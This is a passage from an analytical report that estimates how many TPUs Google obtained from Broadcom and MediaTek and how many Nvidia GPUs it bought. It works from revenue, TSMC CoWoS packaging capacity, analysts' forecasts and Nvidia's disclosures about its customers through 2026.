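0.45 × 0.93 + 0.40 × 0.46 + 0.15 × 2.33 = 0.95 H100e

so they have a combined capacity of about 1.9 million H100e.

Replacing all the v5ps with v6es, with everything else the same, lowers the average price to $5,285 and raises the number of chips by 14%, to almost 2.3 million. But capacity rises by 37%, to 2.6 million H100e. The third row of the table uses a mix close to that in Epoch AI's published counts for 2025, in which the v6e is dominant.

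| Mix, by number of chips | Average price | Number of chips | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% v6e, 40% v5p, 15% v7 | $6,045 | 2.0 million | 1.9 million H100e |
| 85% v6e, 15% v7 | $5,285 | 2.3 million | 2.6 million H100e |
| 87% v6e, 5.5% v5p, 4% v5e, 3.5% v7 | $4,425 | 2.7 million | 2.5 million H100e |

A billion dollars buys about 244,000 v6es with a capacity of 226,000 H100e, or 167,000 v5ps with a capacity of 77,000 H100e. An estimator who assigns a billion dollars to the v6e instead of the v5p therefore counts 46% more chips but about three times as much computing capacity.

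Confusing the v6e with the v7 has the opposite effect. A billion dollars buys only 83,000 v7s, about a third of the number of v6es, but their capacity is 194,000 H100e, just 14% less. This is why the second and third rows differ by almost half a million chips but have nearly the same capacity. The estimate of Google's share of the world's compute therefore depends a lot on how long Broadcom kept making the v5e and v5p, and much less on exactly when it moved from the v6e to the v7.

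In January 2026, Epoch AI revised the mix in its real model to include faster transitions and also assumed slightly lower margins. As in the example, estimated capacity grew much more than the estimated number of chips, with TPU capacity rising by 36% and the number of chips by only 5%.

### The counts through 2025

Adding up the median counts for each generation and quarter in Epoch AI's data gives these totals:

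| Period | TPUs | Capacity | Average per TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.0 million | 0.19 million H100e | 0.19 H100e |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | 0.73 million H100e | 0.33 H100e |
| January 1 to November 2, 2025 | 2.4 million | 2.2 million H100e | 0.92 H100e |

The number of chips grew only slightly between 2024 and 2025, partly because the second period is two months shorter. Capacity tripled, mainly because the v6e replaced the v5e, which is less than a quarter as fast.

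About 70% of the TPU capacity in the data dates from 2025, so even large errors in the 2023 figures would barely change Google's total. If Google had bought twice as many TPUs in 2023 as the table lists, its total would rise by only about 0.2 million H100e.

The data add up to 3.1 million H100e by November 2, 2025, including a small number of chips from late 2022. Epoch AI later estimated a total of almost 4 million by the end of the year, with a 90% interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. The two figures are fairly consistent. In October 2025 Broadcom was supplying TPUs at about 9,000 H100e a day, a rate that would have brought the total to about 3.65 million by December 31. Production of the v7 was growing at the time, which could explain the remaining difference.

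In its written methodology, Epoch AI assumes that v5p production stayed fairly constant through fiscal 2025, but in its published counts, v5p shipments fall from 134,000 in the last quarter of 2024 to 32,000 in the second quarter of 2025, and then stop. If the methodology is right and Broadcom kept supplying 134,000 v5ps a quarter until early November, Google would have spent about $1.9 billion more on v5ps and that much less on v6es, and its TPU capacity would be almost 0.3 million H100e lower. The total would still be well inside the interval.

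The counts for individual TPU versions are less certain than the total. For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI's interval for the v7 is wide, from 24,000 to 78,000 chips, because nobody outside the companies knew exactly how quickly production was starting. The interval for the total is narrower because some of these errors cancel out. Money that did not go to the v7 went to the v6e, where it bought a similar amount of compute.

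### The third quarter of 2026

Broadcom's AI revenue has since grown to $16.7 billion for the quarter that ended on August 2, 2026, up 221% from a year earlier and 54% from the previous quarter (Broadcom, 2026). The company forecast $21.7 billion for the next quarter, which is more than its AI revenue for all of fiscal 2025.

Josh You's estimate for the third quarter of 2026 is about 800,000 TPUs with a total capacity of 2 million H100e, twice the capacity shipped in the previous quarter. A year earlier, by Epoch AI's count, Broadcom shipped about 780,000 TPUs with a total capacity of 0.8 million H100e. The number of chips was almost the same, but the capacity was 2.5 times as large because the chips were newer. In 2025 more than nine in ten were v6es, and by 2026 most were v7s or newer, each with at least 2.3 H100e.

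Broadcom's revenue allows a rough check. At $12,000 each, 800,000 TPUs would cost $9.6 billion. If XPUs brought in 70–75% of the $16.7 billion, XPU revenue was about $12 billion and TPUs were about four-fifths of it, close to HSBC's forecast of 78% for Google in 2026. But most of the calendar quarter falls after August 2, and if Broadcom's forecast is used for those weeks, XPU revenue would be $14–15 billion and TPUs about two-thirds of it. Either way, Broadcom's revenue was large enough to include 800,000 TPUs, but it is also consistent with 700,000 or 900,000.

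The growth rates are more puzzling. The number of TPUs rose by about 65% from the previous quarter, and the average chip also became faster and so probably more expensive. Broadcom's revenue from TPUs should therefore have grown by more than 65%, but its total AI revenue grew by 54%. TPUs may have become a larger share of Broadcom's AI revenue, or Google may have paid less per chip than the older prices suggest.

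The disputed price of the v7 now matters much more than it did for 2025, when Google had spent less than $1 billion on it by early November. In the third quarter of 2026, $9.6 billion would buy 800,000 v7s (1.9 million H100e) at $12,000 each, or 1.2 million (2.8 million H100e) at the research firm's price of $8,000. The price of the TPU 8i is also unknown, but Broadcom had only just begun shipping it and, according to StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, was still delivering the v7 in high volume.

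### Racks, new customers and MediaTek

Epoch AI prices only the TPU module and leaves networking out of both the revenue and the cost. This works as long as Broadcom's XPU revenue comes from selling modules. But Broadcom has also begun to sell whole racks, which are cabinets holding many chips along with their cooling, power supplies and cables. In September 2025, Broadcom announced more than $10 billion of orders for AI racks from one new customer, according to StatementDog's transcript.

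Racks bring in much more revenue per chip than modules do. An estimate in The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* values 400,000 v7s for Anthropic at $10 billion in finished racks. That is $25,000 per chip, about twice Epoch AI's price for the module. An estimator who mistook the $10 billion for module sales and divided it by $12,000 would get 833,000 chips, more than double the real number.

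Applying Broadcom's usual margin to racks would also be a mistake. According to StatementDog's summary of the company's December 2025 earnings call, *博通 (AVGO) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, sales of systems such as whole racks reduce Broadcom's gross margin. Broadcom earns less on parts it buys from others and passes on. An estimator would need to know how much of each quarter's XPU revenue came from racks and apply a separate price to that part. Epoch AI plans to adjust its TPU prices from 2026 onward to the average that all direct customers pay, which would solve the problem if that average were known.

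A second difficulty is that TPUs in racks sold to Anthropic never belong to Google. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic committed to buying more than 400,000 TPUs directly, in addition to those it rents through Google's cloud. Even an accurate count of Broadcom's TPU shipments in 2026 therefore overstates how many Google bought.

Broadcom's other customers are growing too. The company had two main XPU customers in 2024 and six by the middle of 2026, and it does not publish how much each one pays. In 2024 Epoch AI could subtract Meta's spending because Meta had reported it. With six customers, an estimator would need several such figures. Errors in estimating the TPU share also matter more as revenue grows. If XPUs bring in $12 billion in a quarter, an error of ten percentage points in the TPU share amounts to $1.2 billion, or about 100,000 v7s (230,000 H100e). The same error over all of fiscal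 2025 would have amounted to $1.3 billion.

Google now has a second TPU supplier, MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer working on part of the eighth generation. Google's payments to MediaTek don't appear in Broadcom's revenue, so counting TPUs from that revenue misses these chips. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* cites a TrendForce report that MediaTek initially booked 20,000 wafers of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for the program and could have 150,000 by 2027. Bookings show planned capacity rather than delivered chips, but an increase of that size would mean the Broadcom method misses more and more TPUs.

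Sources disagree about which chip MediaTek supplies. A summary of The Next Web's *Google launches Ironwood TPU and previews eighth gen split* assigns the TPU 8t to Broadcom and the TPU 8i to MediaTek, with both due in late 2027, but Broadcom says it is already shipping the 8i. A company is a better source on its own shipments than an early press report, so MediaTek's chip is more likely to be the 8t. The two chips have different jobs, so an estimator converting them to H100e can't give MediaTek's chips the same rating as Broadcom's.

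Broadcom is likely to remain a major supplier. In April 2026 it announced a long-term agreement to develop and supply several more generations of TPUs, according to a transcript published by VectorShift. Tom's Hardware reports that the agreement lasts until at least 2031. But the revenue method will also need the second supplier's accounts and prices. Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, estimates that using both suppliers could lower Google's cost per chip by up to 30% compared with buying only from Broadcom. At a 30% lower price, the same spending buys 43% more chips, so applying Broadcom's old prices to all of Google's spending would undercount them.

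## Counting TPUs from factory capacity and analysts' forecasts

The revenue method depends on what Google pays for a TPU, which Google keeps private. Supply-chain analysts don't need the price because they start from factory capacity. TSMC makes the TPU's processor dies and, as of early 2026, also did the advanced packaging for all TPUs. An analyst who knows how much of TSMC's packaging capacity goes to Google's chips can estimate how many TPUs will be made.

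### From packaging capacity to chips

In the CoWoS process, TSMC mounts the logic dies and the stacks of HBM on an interposer, a layer of silicon with wiring that connects them. It cuts the interposers from a separate set of 12-inch wafers, and these are the "CoWoS wafers" in analysts' reports. The calculation is:

number of TPUs = CoWoS wafers for Google's chips × packages per wafer × packaging yield

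Fewer packages fit on a wafer if they are bigger. Epoch AI estimates the number per wafer from the size of the dies and of the HBM stacks, which measure 11 by 11 millimeters each. The yield, or fraction of packages that work, is 95–99% for the version of CoWoS that TPUs use.

An analyst could start from the logic wafers instead, but the yield of working dies is much less certain, typically 50–85%. Logic capacity also hardly limits the number of AI chips. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used only about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic capacity in 2025, compared with about 87% of its CoWoS capacity.

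TSMC does not disclose its CoWoS capacity, so analysts estimate it from information from suppliers and packaging companies. Deep News' *JPMorgan Raises TPU Forecast Again on CoWoS Capacity Support* (2026) reports, for example, that in January 2026 the bank expected Broadcom to get 230,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026 and MediaTek 18,000, and Google's TPU shipments to reach 3.7 million.

Broadcom also needs wafers for its other customers. Suppose that 85% of its wafers are for TPUs, the same as the share of Broadcom's XPU revenue that Epoch AI assigned to Google for early 2026. Then:

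230,000 × 0.85 + 18,000 = 213,500 wafers

3.7 million ÷ 213,500 = 17.3 working TPUs per wafer

With a yield of 97%, each wafer would hold about 18 packages. If it held only 16, the same wafers would produce 3.3 million TPUs. The count would also be 3.3 million if Google's share of Broadcom's wafers were 75% instead of 85%. Varying the yield across its whole range changes the count by only about 2% in either direction.

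The wafer allocations are uncertain too. In July 2025 Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia to need 595,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026, according to SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025). Six months later JPMorgan estimated 700,000. The difference of 105,000 wafers is about half of Google's allotment in the example.

Finally, Epoch AI assumes that a chip leaves the factory about eight weeks after it enters packaging, with a range of six to ten. If TSMC packaged TPUs at a constant rate through 2026, it would use about 33,000 of the 213,500 wafers in the last eight weeks, and Google would receive those chips in 2027. In 2026 Google would also receive the chips from the last eight weeks of 2025, when TPU production used far fewer wafers, so deliveries in 2026 would be almost 10% lower than production. The gap would be wider if production sped up during the year.

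The factory method has done well in one comparison with a company's own figure. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used CoWoS allocations to forecast that TSMC would produce 1.1 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips that year. Amazon later disclosed a total of 1.4 million, of which Epoch AI attributes roughly 300,000 to 2024, leaving 1.1 million for 2025. The division between years is rough, so the close match is partly luck. But Epoch AI's first estimate, based on data-center records, was 2.5 million.

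### Epoch AI's components model

Epoch AI also runs the calculation in the opposite direction. Its model starts from the number of chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon each received in every quarter of 2024 and 2025, and estimates the components needed to make them:

logic wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

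HBM spending = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

The packaging yield appears in all three because a failed package wastes the die and the memory as well as the interposer. The model assigns two-thirds of each quarter's CoWoS and HBM to the quarter before, to allow for the delay. It then compares the totals with the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates CoWoS supply by interpolating linearly between analysts' year-end estimates of capacity, which rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. It estimates the supply of logic wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue by the price of a wafer, and the supply of HBM by dividing a memory maker's revenue by its market share.

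Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists checking the chip counts among the model's uses. The results are close to most outside estimates:

| Quantity | Epoch AI | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Google's CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 81,000 | Global Semi Research: about 80,000; JPMorgan: 96,000 for all of Broadcom |
| Google's CoWoS wafers, 2024 | 51,000 | JPMorgan: 70,000 for all of Broadcom |
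| Google's share of CoWoS, 2025 | about 13% | SemiWiki: 13% |
| Google's share of HBM by value, 2025 | 8% | TrendForce: 9% |
| Nvidia's CoWoS wafers, 2024 | 187,000 | JPMorgan: 192,000 |
| Nvidia's share of HBM by value, 2025 | 69% | TrendForce: 68% |
| Amazon's share of HBM by value, 2025 | 6% | TrendForce: 8% |

JPMorgan's higher wafer figures for Broadcom may include chips for Meta and other customers. If all of those wafers were Google's, Epoch AI's TPU count would be about 16% too low for 2025 and 27% too low for 2024. The 2024 error would matter less for Google's total compute, because that year's chips were slow.

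Epoch AI takes some of its figures for total CoWoS capacity from SemiWiki, so the two shares are partly based on the same totals. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The model's chip numbers come from Broadcom's revenue, so it isn't an independent count of TPUs. It can only be used to check whether those numbers fit what the factories could make.

That test is quite loose. The four companies' estimated use leaves about 13% of the 2025 CoWoS supply, or roughly 83,000 wafers, unaccounted for. This is slightly more than the model assigns to Google, so Google could have received twice as many TPUs as Epoch AI estimates without the total exceeding TSMC's capacity. The actual room was smaller, because Meta, Microsoft and others outside the model also needed packaging. The margin for memory was similar over the whole year but much smaller by the last quarter,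 when the four companies were using an estimated 97% of the world's HBM.

Counting packages is also a poor way to detect errors in the production mix. Epoch AI's January 2026 revision greatly increased Google's TPU capacity but barely changed the number of chips. HBM is more informative because a v5p has 63 gigabytes more than a v6e. But a difference of one percentage point between two estimates of Google's HBM share, like the one between Epoch AI and TrendForce, is worth about $350 million. At $10–20 per gigabyte, that would cover the extra memory needed if some 300,000 to 550,000 chips were v5ps instead of v6es.

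The totals also depend on the assumed delays and on how the model treats inventories. A separate analysis by Epoch AI assumed that logic production came 16 weeks before shipment instead of 10, and found that the same four companies used over 90% of CoWoS and 12% of advanced logic in 2025. Epoch AI is fairly confident in its annual figures but less so in its quarterly ones.

### The published forecasts

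Bank analysts usually send their forecasts to clients, and the public learns about them from the press. Fortune (2025) reported Morgan Stanley's estimate that about 5 million TPUs would be bought in 2027, roughly 67% more than the bank had previously expected. AIgazine gives the bank's 2028 estimate as 7 million. In August 2026, Duprey (2026) reported that the Chinese broker GF Securities forecast 8.8 million TPUs for 2027, about triple the 2.76 million it counted for 2024 and roughly double its forecast for 2026.

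DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher with its own research arm, released *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* in October 2026. DIGITIMES forecasts that Google will ship 8.009 million TPUs in 2027, according to UDN's *2027年高階AI加速器突破2500萬顆 ASIC出貨首超GPU*. That would be a 134% increase, which implies about 3.4 million in 2026. Asianet Newsable reported the forecasts that the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo published on X in November 2026. They run to 2029, when he expects 16–18 million TPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028* quotes Fubon Research's forecast from a client note.

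| Date | Author | Reported by | What it counts | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Morgan Stanley | Fortune, AIgazine | purchases | | 5 million | 7 million |
| January 2026 | JPMorgan | Deep News | shipments | 3.7 million | 5 million | |
| August 2026 | GF Securities | Duprey | shipments | 4.5 million | 8.8 million | |
| October 2026 | DIGITIMES | UDN | shipments | 3.4 million (implied) | 8.0 million | |
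| November 2026 | Ming-Chi Kuo | Asianet Newsable | shipments, given new orders | | 8–9 million | 14–15 million |
| 2026 | Fubon Research | Tom's Hardware | planned orders, ninth generation only | | | 12–15 million |

Counterpoint Research publishes shares and growth rates, not TPU counts. Its *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (2026) forecasts that Google's share of custom AI chip shipments will fall from 64% in 2024 to 52% in 2027 while the market triples. Google's own shipments would therefore grow by a factor of about 2.4. Applying that growth to Epoch AI's figure of 2.2 million TPUs in 2024 gives 5.4 million in 2027, and applying it to GF's count gives 6.7 million. Counterpoint compares wafer supply with growth in capital spending and AI use, so its forecast doesn't depend on factory capacity alone.

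Forecasts for 2027 rose from about 5 million TPUs to 8 million or more within a year. TSMC could probably package that many, but Google would need a much larger share of its capacity. JPMorgan's 2027 allocations of 350,000 wafers for Broadcom and 55,000 for MediaTek imply about 14 TPUs per wafer, again assuming 85% of Broadcom's wafers are for Google. At that rate, 8 million TPUs need about 560,000 wafers. Morgan Stanley expects CoWoS capacity to reach 160,000–170,000 wafers a month by 2027, according to Longport. If capacity rises steadily to that level from JPMorgan's figure of 115,000 at the end of 2026, TSMC could process about 1.7 million wafers during 2027. Google would need a third of them, compared with the 13% it used in 2025.

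Fubon's analysts doubt that TSMC alone could meet Google's demand in 2028. Jacobs, in *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028*, describes Intel's packaging as a possible addition. Google could not simply move its orders between the two companies, because a package designed for Intel's process is not directly compatible with the version of TSMC's CoWoS packaging meant for large multi-die chips.

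### Testing the 2026 forecasts

Epoch AI's revenue-based estimates now cover three quarters of 2026. It put first-quarter shipments at 441,000 TPUs, with a 90% interval of 261,000 to 628,000. The 800,000 that You estimated for the third quarter, and the growth rate that went with it, imply about 485,000 for the second. That is 1.7 million in nine months. To reach the forecasts, Google's suppliers would have to deliver the rest in the fourth quarter:

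| Forecast for 2026 | Needed in the fourth quarter | Compared with the third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| DIGITIMES: 3.4 million | 1.7 million | 2.1 times |
| JPMorgan: 3.7 million | 2.0 million | 2.5 times |
| GF Securities: 4.5 million | 2.8 million | 3.5 times |

If shipments grew by another 65% in the fourth quarter, they would reach 1.3 million TPUs, and the year's total would be 3.0 million. Epoch AI counts only Broadcom's TPUs, and MediaTek's 18,000 wafers could add about 300,000. DIGITIMES's forecast would then be almost right, JPMorgan's somewhat high and GF's much too high.

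GF starts from a count of 2.854 million TPUs for 2025, which is close to Epoch AI's 2.4 million through November 2 when that figure is extended to the full year. The two disagree about 2026, when Broadcom moved to the larger and more expensive v7. By Epoch AI's count, total TPU shipments in the second quarter of 2026 were lower than shipments of the v6e alone a year earlier.

But the test depends on Epoch AI's estimate that a v7 costs $12,000. If the price were $8,000, the same revenue would mean up to 50% more chips, or as many as 2.6 million in the first nine months. Reaching GF's forecast would then take another 1.9 million in the fourth quarter, which is possible if growth is similar to the third quarter's. GF's forecast looks high unless Google pays much less than Epoch AI thinks.

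The packaging delay could also explain part of the difference. Suppose Google receives 1.3 million TPUs in the fourth quarter of 2026 and 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2027. Under Epoch AI's rule, two-thirds of that 1.7 million enter packaging in 2026. TSMC would then start packaging about 3.9 million TPUs in 2026, although Google would receive only 3.0 million. JPMorgan's 3.7 million would be a reasonable forecast of the chips entering packaging but too high for deliveries.

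### Why analysts' counts differ

Some published figures describe orders or plans. According to Tom's Hardware, Google intends to order 12–15 million ninth-generation TPUs, while Jacobs writes that it plans to deploy them by 2028. Orders can be delayed by months without being cancelled. JPMorgan cut its 2026 forecast for Amazon's Trainium because of timing problems but did not change its total for the chips' lifetime, and Counterpoint Research says MediaTek's large-scale TPU production is about a year late.

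Kuo's figures also show why orders can't simply be added to shipments. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic to seek about 26 million TPUs across 2028 and 2029, out of total shipments of 30–33 million. Meeting that demand in full would leave 4–7 million over the two years for Google's own work and all its other customers, fewer than total shipments in 2027 alone. Either OpenAI and Anthropic will get fewer TPUs than they seek, or Google's own purchases will fall sharply.

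Confusing dies with packages can cause much larger errors. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said 6 million Blackwell GPUs had shipped through October 2025, but he counted the two dies in each package separately, so the actual number was 3 million. The ninth-generation TPU will have four compute dies, so Fubon's 12–15 million chips would contain 48–60 million compute dies. An analyst who mistook die orders for TPU orders would overestimate the number of TPUs by a factor of four.

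Analysts don't always count the same products either. Fubon's figure covers only the ninth generation, whereas Kuo's total for 2028 also includes eighth-generation chips. A count limited to Broadcom leaves out MediaTek, and Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* forecasts that MediaTek will supply a quarter of all custom AI chips in 2028. Differences between estimates can be large. For example, Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million Trainium and Inferentia chips in 2024, while Epoch AI, using SemiAnalysis' production estimates, gets about 500,000.

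The number of TPUs per wafer depends on the chip generation. Epoch AI's figures for 2025 imply more than 30 TPUs per CoWoS wafer, mostly v6es, compared with about 17 in JPMorgan's forecast for 2026. Applying the 2025 ratio to the 2026 wafers would give more than 6 million TPUs. The ratio will get harder to track if Google introduces new chips more often. Lin (2026), in *Google outlines AI compute expansion, speeds TPU cycle to 6 months*, reports that Google is shortening the cycle to half a year.

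The people who pay for these forecasts often trade on them. SemiAnalysis lists large investors among the clients of its *Accelerator Industry Model*, along with hyperscalers and chip companies. Investors want to hear of a change in orders before others do, so analysts revise their forecasts often. Counterpoint Research's *AI ASICs Shipment Forecast, Dec 2025* (2025) announced a large revision for 2026, mainly because of TPUs. Peddie's *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* reports that forecasts of 2026 TPU production rose from about 2 million to about 4 million around the same time. A forecast that gets the direction of such a change right can be useful to a trader even if the number of chips turns out to be wrong.

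Analysts and reporters also reuse one another's figures. Morgan Stanley's figures of 5 million TPUs for 2027 and 7 million for 2028 referred to purchases. TrendForce, citing Taiwan's Commercial Times, gives the same numbers for production, and Peddie repeats them as production forecasts. Because the round numbers match in both years, they probably come from a single estimate and should not be counted as three separate ones.

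## Dividing Nvidia's sales among Google and its rivals

Almost all of Google's GPUs come from Nvidia. Epoch AI knows of no large purchases of AMD's AI chips by Google, which considered offering them to cloud customers but decided against it because demand was weak. The total number of Nvidia GPUs is fairly well established. It is harder to work out how many of them Google bought, because Nvidia doesn't name its customers. Epoch AI's calculation has three parts:

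Google's GPUs = Nvidia's sales, without chips designed for China × Google's share of Nvidia's revenue × a correction for discounts

### How many GPUs Nvidia has sold

Nvidia reports its data-center revenue every quarter, split into compute and networking. In fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025, compute brought in $102.3 billion of the $115.3 billion total. Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of compute revenue comes from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services.

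The next step is to split the revenue by chip type, using what Nvidia tells investors, and divide by the average price to get the number of chips. For example, Blackwell GPUs brought in $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 in a GB200 system costs $33,000–42,000. At $37,000 each, $11 billion corresponds to about 300,000 GPUs, or roughly 750,000 H100e.

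The price ranges are wide partly because Nvidia sells some GPUs inside complete servers, so its compute revenue also includes other server parts. The model's results are fairly close to the Hopper and Blackwell totals Nvidia has disclosed. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100e by the end of 2025.

### What Nvidia tells investors about its buyers

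Nvidia regularly reports the combined share of its data-center revenue that comes from its biggest customers. The last column of the table is Epoch AI's interpretation.

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's term | Share of data-center revenue | Companies probably included |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | cloud service providers | roughly 45% | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle |
| January 2025 | large cloud service providers | about 50% | the same four |
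| April 2025 | large cloud service providers | just under 50% | the same four |
| July 2025 | large cloud service providers | about 50% | the same four |
| January 2026 | hyperscalers | slightly over 50% | the same four and Meta |

The wording changes in the last row. The earlier statements probably leave out Meta, because it has no cloud division. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia's chief financial officer referred to the "top five cloud providers and hyperscalers", which must include both Meta and Oracle. If Meta accounted for about 13% of revenue, these five companies made up about 63% in July 2025, so "slightly over 50%" six months later was a fall of around ten percentage points, although the two statements look almost the same. Nvidia also said that its other customers had led the growth in the January quarter.

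Many hyperscalers get their Nvidia hardware through server makers such as Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro, which buy the GPUs and build them into servers. Nvidia's regulatory filings give the revenue shares of its largest direct customers without naming them. These customers are mostly server makers and other intermediaries, so the filings are little help in estimating Google's share of Nvidia's sales.

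Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's statements to investors cover purchases through intermediaries as well as direct ones. This makes sense, because Nvidia uses the statements to describe how much it depends on a few buyers, and counting only direct sales would greatly understate that dependence. But Nvidia's percentages are partly estimates, because it has to estimate indirect sales from purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data.

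### What analysts say about each company

Nvidia's statements limit the total for the group but don't show how much each company bought, so Epoch AI uses estimates from Bloomberg analysts and Omdia. It had already combined Bloomberg's data with Nvidia's 45% statement in an earlier estimate of who owned the most computing capacity.

Bloomberg's analysts estimated each company's share of Nvidia's total revenue, first in August 2024 and again in January 2025. Omdia instead counted the chips that each company bought in 2024. Its total for Nvidia was much lower than Epoch AI's, possibly because it covered only part of the year, so Epoch AI uses the proportions between the companies rather than the counts themselves. Omdia's five buyers had 1,199,000 chips between them, and Epoch AI scales this to 45% of Nvidia's total revenue. Google's part is then:

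169,000 ÷ 1,199,000 × 45% = 6.3%

| | Bloomberg, August 2024 | Bloomberg, January 2025 | Omdia's chip count | Omdia's count as a share | Epoch AI's rounded average | Share of data-center revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 19% | 485,000 | 18% | 19% | 21% |
| Meta | 10% | 9.3% | 224,000 | 8.4% | 9.5% | 11% |
| Amazon | 6% | 7.5% | 196,000 | 7.4% | 7% | 8% |
| Google | 7% | 5.6% | 169,000 | 6.3% | 7% | 8% |
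| Oracle | | | 125,000 | 4.7% | | |

The last column is higher because Nvidia's total revenue includes gaming GPUs and other products that hyperscalers have little use for. Data-center products made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024. A company that bought only data-center products and accounted for 7% of total revenue would account for about 8% of data-center revenue (7% ÷ 0.88).

Epoch AI's average for Google is slightly too high. The three estimates average 6.3%, which would be 7.2% of data-center revenue instead of 8%. Using the lower figure would reduce the estimate of Google's 2024 purchases by about a tenth.

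On the other hand, Omdia's counts may be too low. In January 2024 Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper GPUs that year, about 50% more than Omdia counted. Meta never confirmed that it bought that many. If it did, and if Omdia undercounted every company by the same proportion, Google bought about 257,000 chips instead of 169,000. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 2.7 million Hoppers in 2024, so Google's share would be 9.5% with the higher count and 6.3% with Omdia's. Epoch AI's estimate of 8% is near the middle of that range.

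### Adjusting the shares for 2025

The analysts' estimates end around January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Nvidia fleet grew from about 430,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.24 million a year later, so about two-thirds of it dates from 2025. For that year, Epoch AI has to adjust the analysts' older shares to fit newer evidence.

| | Share of data-center revenue, 2024 | Share of data-center revenue, 2025 |
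|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | about 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | about 9% |
| Google | 8% | about 9% |
| Oracle | roughly 5% | 7–8% |

Epoch AI makes two adjustments to reach Google's 9%. It first subtracts one percentage point because Bloomberg's more recent estimate put Google clearly behind Amazon. It then adds two points because Nvidia said the four large cloud companies made up about half of its data-center revenue. The analysts' figures added up to only 37% for Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and Oracle presumably had less than 8%, so the four companies' combined share must be at least five points higher than these figures imply. Epoch AI gives two of those points to Google and two to Amazon.

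The same steps would raise Amazon's share from 8% to 11%, because Amazon gains the percentage point that Google loses. But Epoch AI's final figure for Amazon is also about 9%, and Epoch AI says it treats the two companies alike. Lower shares in the last quarter can explain only part of the difference.

Subtraction also suggests that 18% is slightly low for Amazon and Google together in the first half of 2025. If Microsoft had 21% and Oracle 7.5%, Amazon and Google would have needed about 21.5% for the four companies to total 50%. An equal split would give Google almost 11%. Google's share would be smaller if Amazon bought more than Google did, as Bloomberg's later estimate suggests, or if Microsoft or Oracle bought more than Epoch AI thinks.

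Oracle's purchases therefore affect the estimate for Google, but there is little evidence about them. Oracle's capital expenditure was about $35 billion in the four quarters through November 2025, around half of Meta's, which suggests a share of about 6%. Epoch AI raises this to 7–8% because Oracle leases its data centers and spends most of its capital budget on equipment. As a check, a 7–8% share implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle's largest site, in Abilene, Texas, had about half that many by September. That proportion is plausible for a company with one very large AI customer, OpenAI, and several smaller ones.

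For the quarter that ended in January 2026, Epoch AI lowers all five shares so that they add up to 53%. If they added up to about 60% before and all fell by the same proportion, Google's share went from 9% to 8%.

The shares should not be applied to later quarters without being rechecked. Nvidia (2026) reported data-center revenue of $89.0 billion for the quarter that ended on July 26, 2026, up 117% from a year earlier. At that level, an error of one percentage point in Google's share amounts to $890 million a quarter.

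### Testing the shares against capital spending

The hyperscalers publish their capital expenditure but not how much of it they spend on Nvidia's products. To check an estimate of a company's share of Nvidia's data-center revenue, Epoch AI multiplies that revenue by the share and compares the result with the company's capital expenditure. If the ratio changes implausibly, the estimate is probably wrong.

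This works fairly well for Microsoft and Meta because they rely mainly on Nvidia for AI computing, with much smaller amounts of AMD's GPUs and their own chips. The analysts' estimates imply that Nvidia's part of their capital expenditure rose quickly during 2023 and reached about 30% in 2024, as one would expect when AI is taking up more of their budgets. But if Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia's part of Meta's spending would have fallen, even though that spending was growing rapidly, presumably because of AI. A share of 13–14% gives a slight rise instead, so Epoch AI raised its estimate for Meta.

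Epoch AI also worked in the opposite direction, starting from each company's capital expenditure and estimating how much of it went to Nvidia. This put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's 2025 data-center revenue and Microsoft at about 18%, both lower than the shares Epoch AI adopted. The two tests support the general size of the estimates but give conflicting results on whether Meta's share rose.

For Google, the test hardly narrows the range. Its capital expenditure was about $90 billion in 2025, and Nvidia's data-center revenue was roughly $200 billion, so different shares would mean:

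| Google's share of Nvidia's data-center revenue | Google's spending on Nvidia products | Part of Google's capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10 billion | 11% |
| 9% | $18 billion | 20% |
| 15% | $30 billion | 33% |

All three are possible because nobody outside Google knows how much it spends on TPU data centers. The TPUs themselves cost $12–13 billion in 2025, but Google also needed buildings, power equipment, servers and networks for them, and Epoch AI thinks the full cost was probably several times higher. If it was three times as high, about $53 billion remained for everything else. Spending $30 billion of that on Nvidia's products would leave $23 billion for ordinary servers, GPU buildings and all other projects. That would be tight, but it can't be ruled out.

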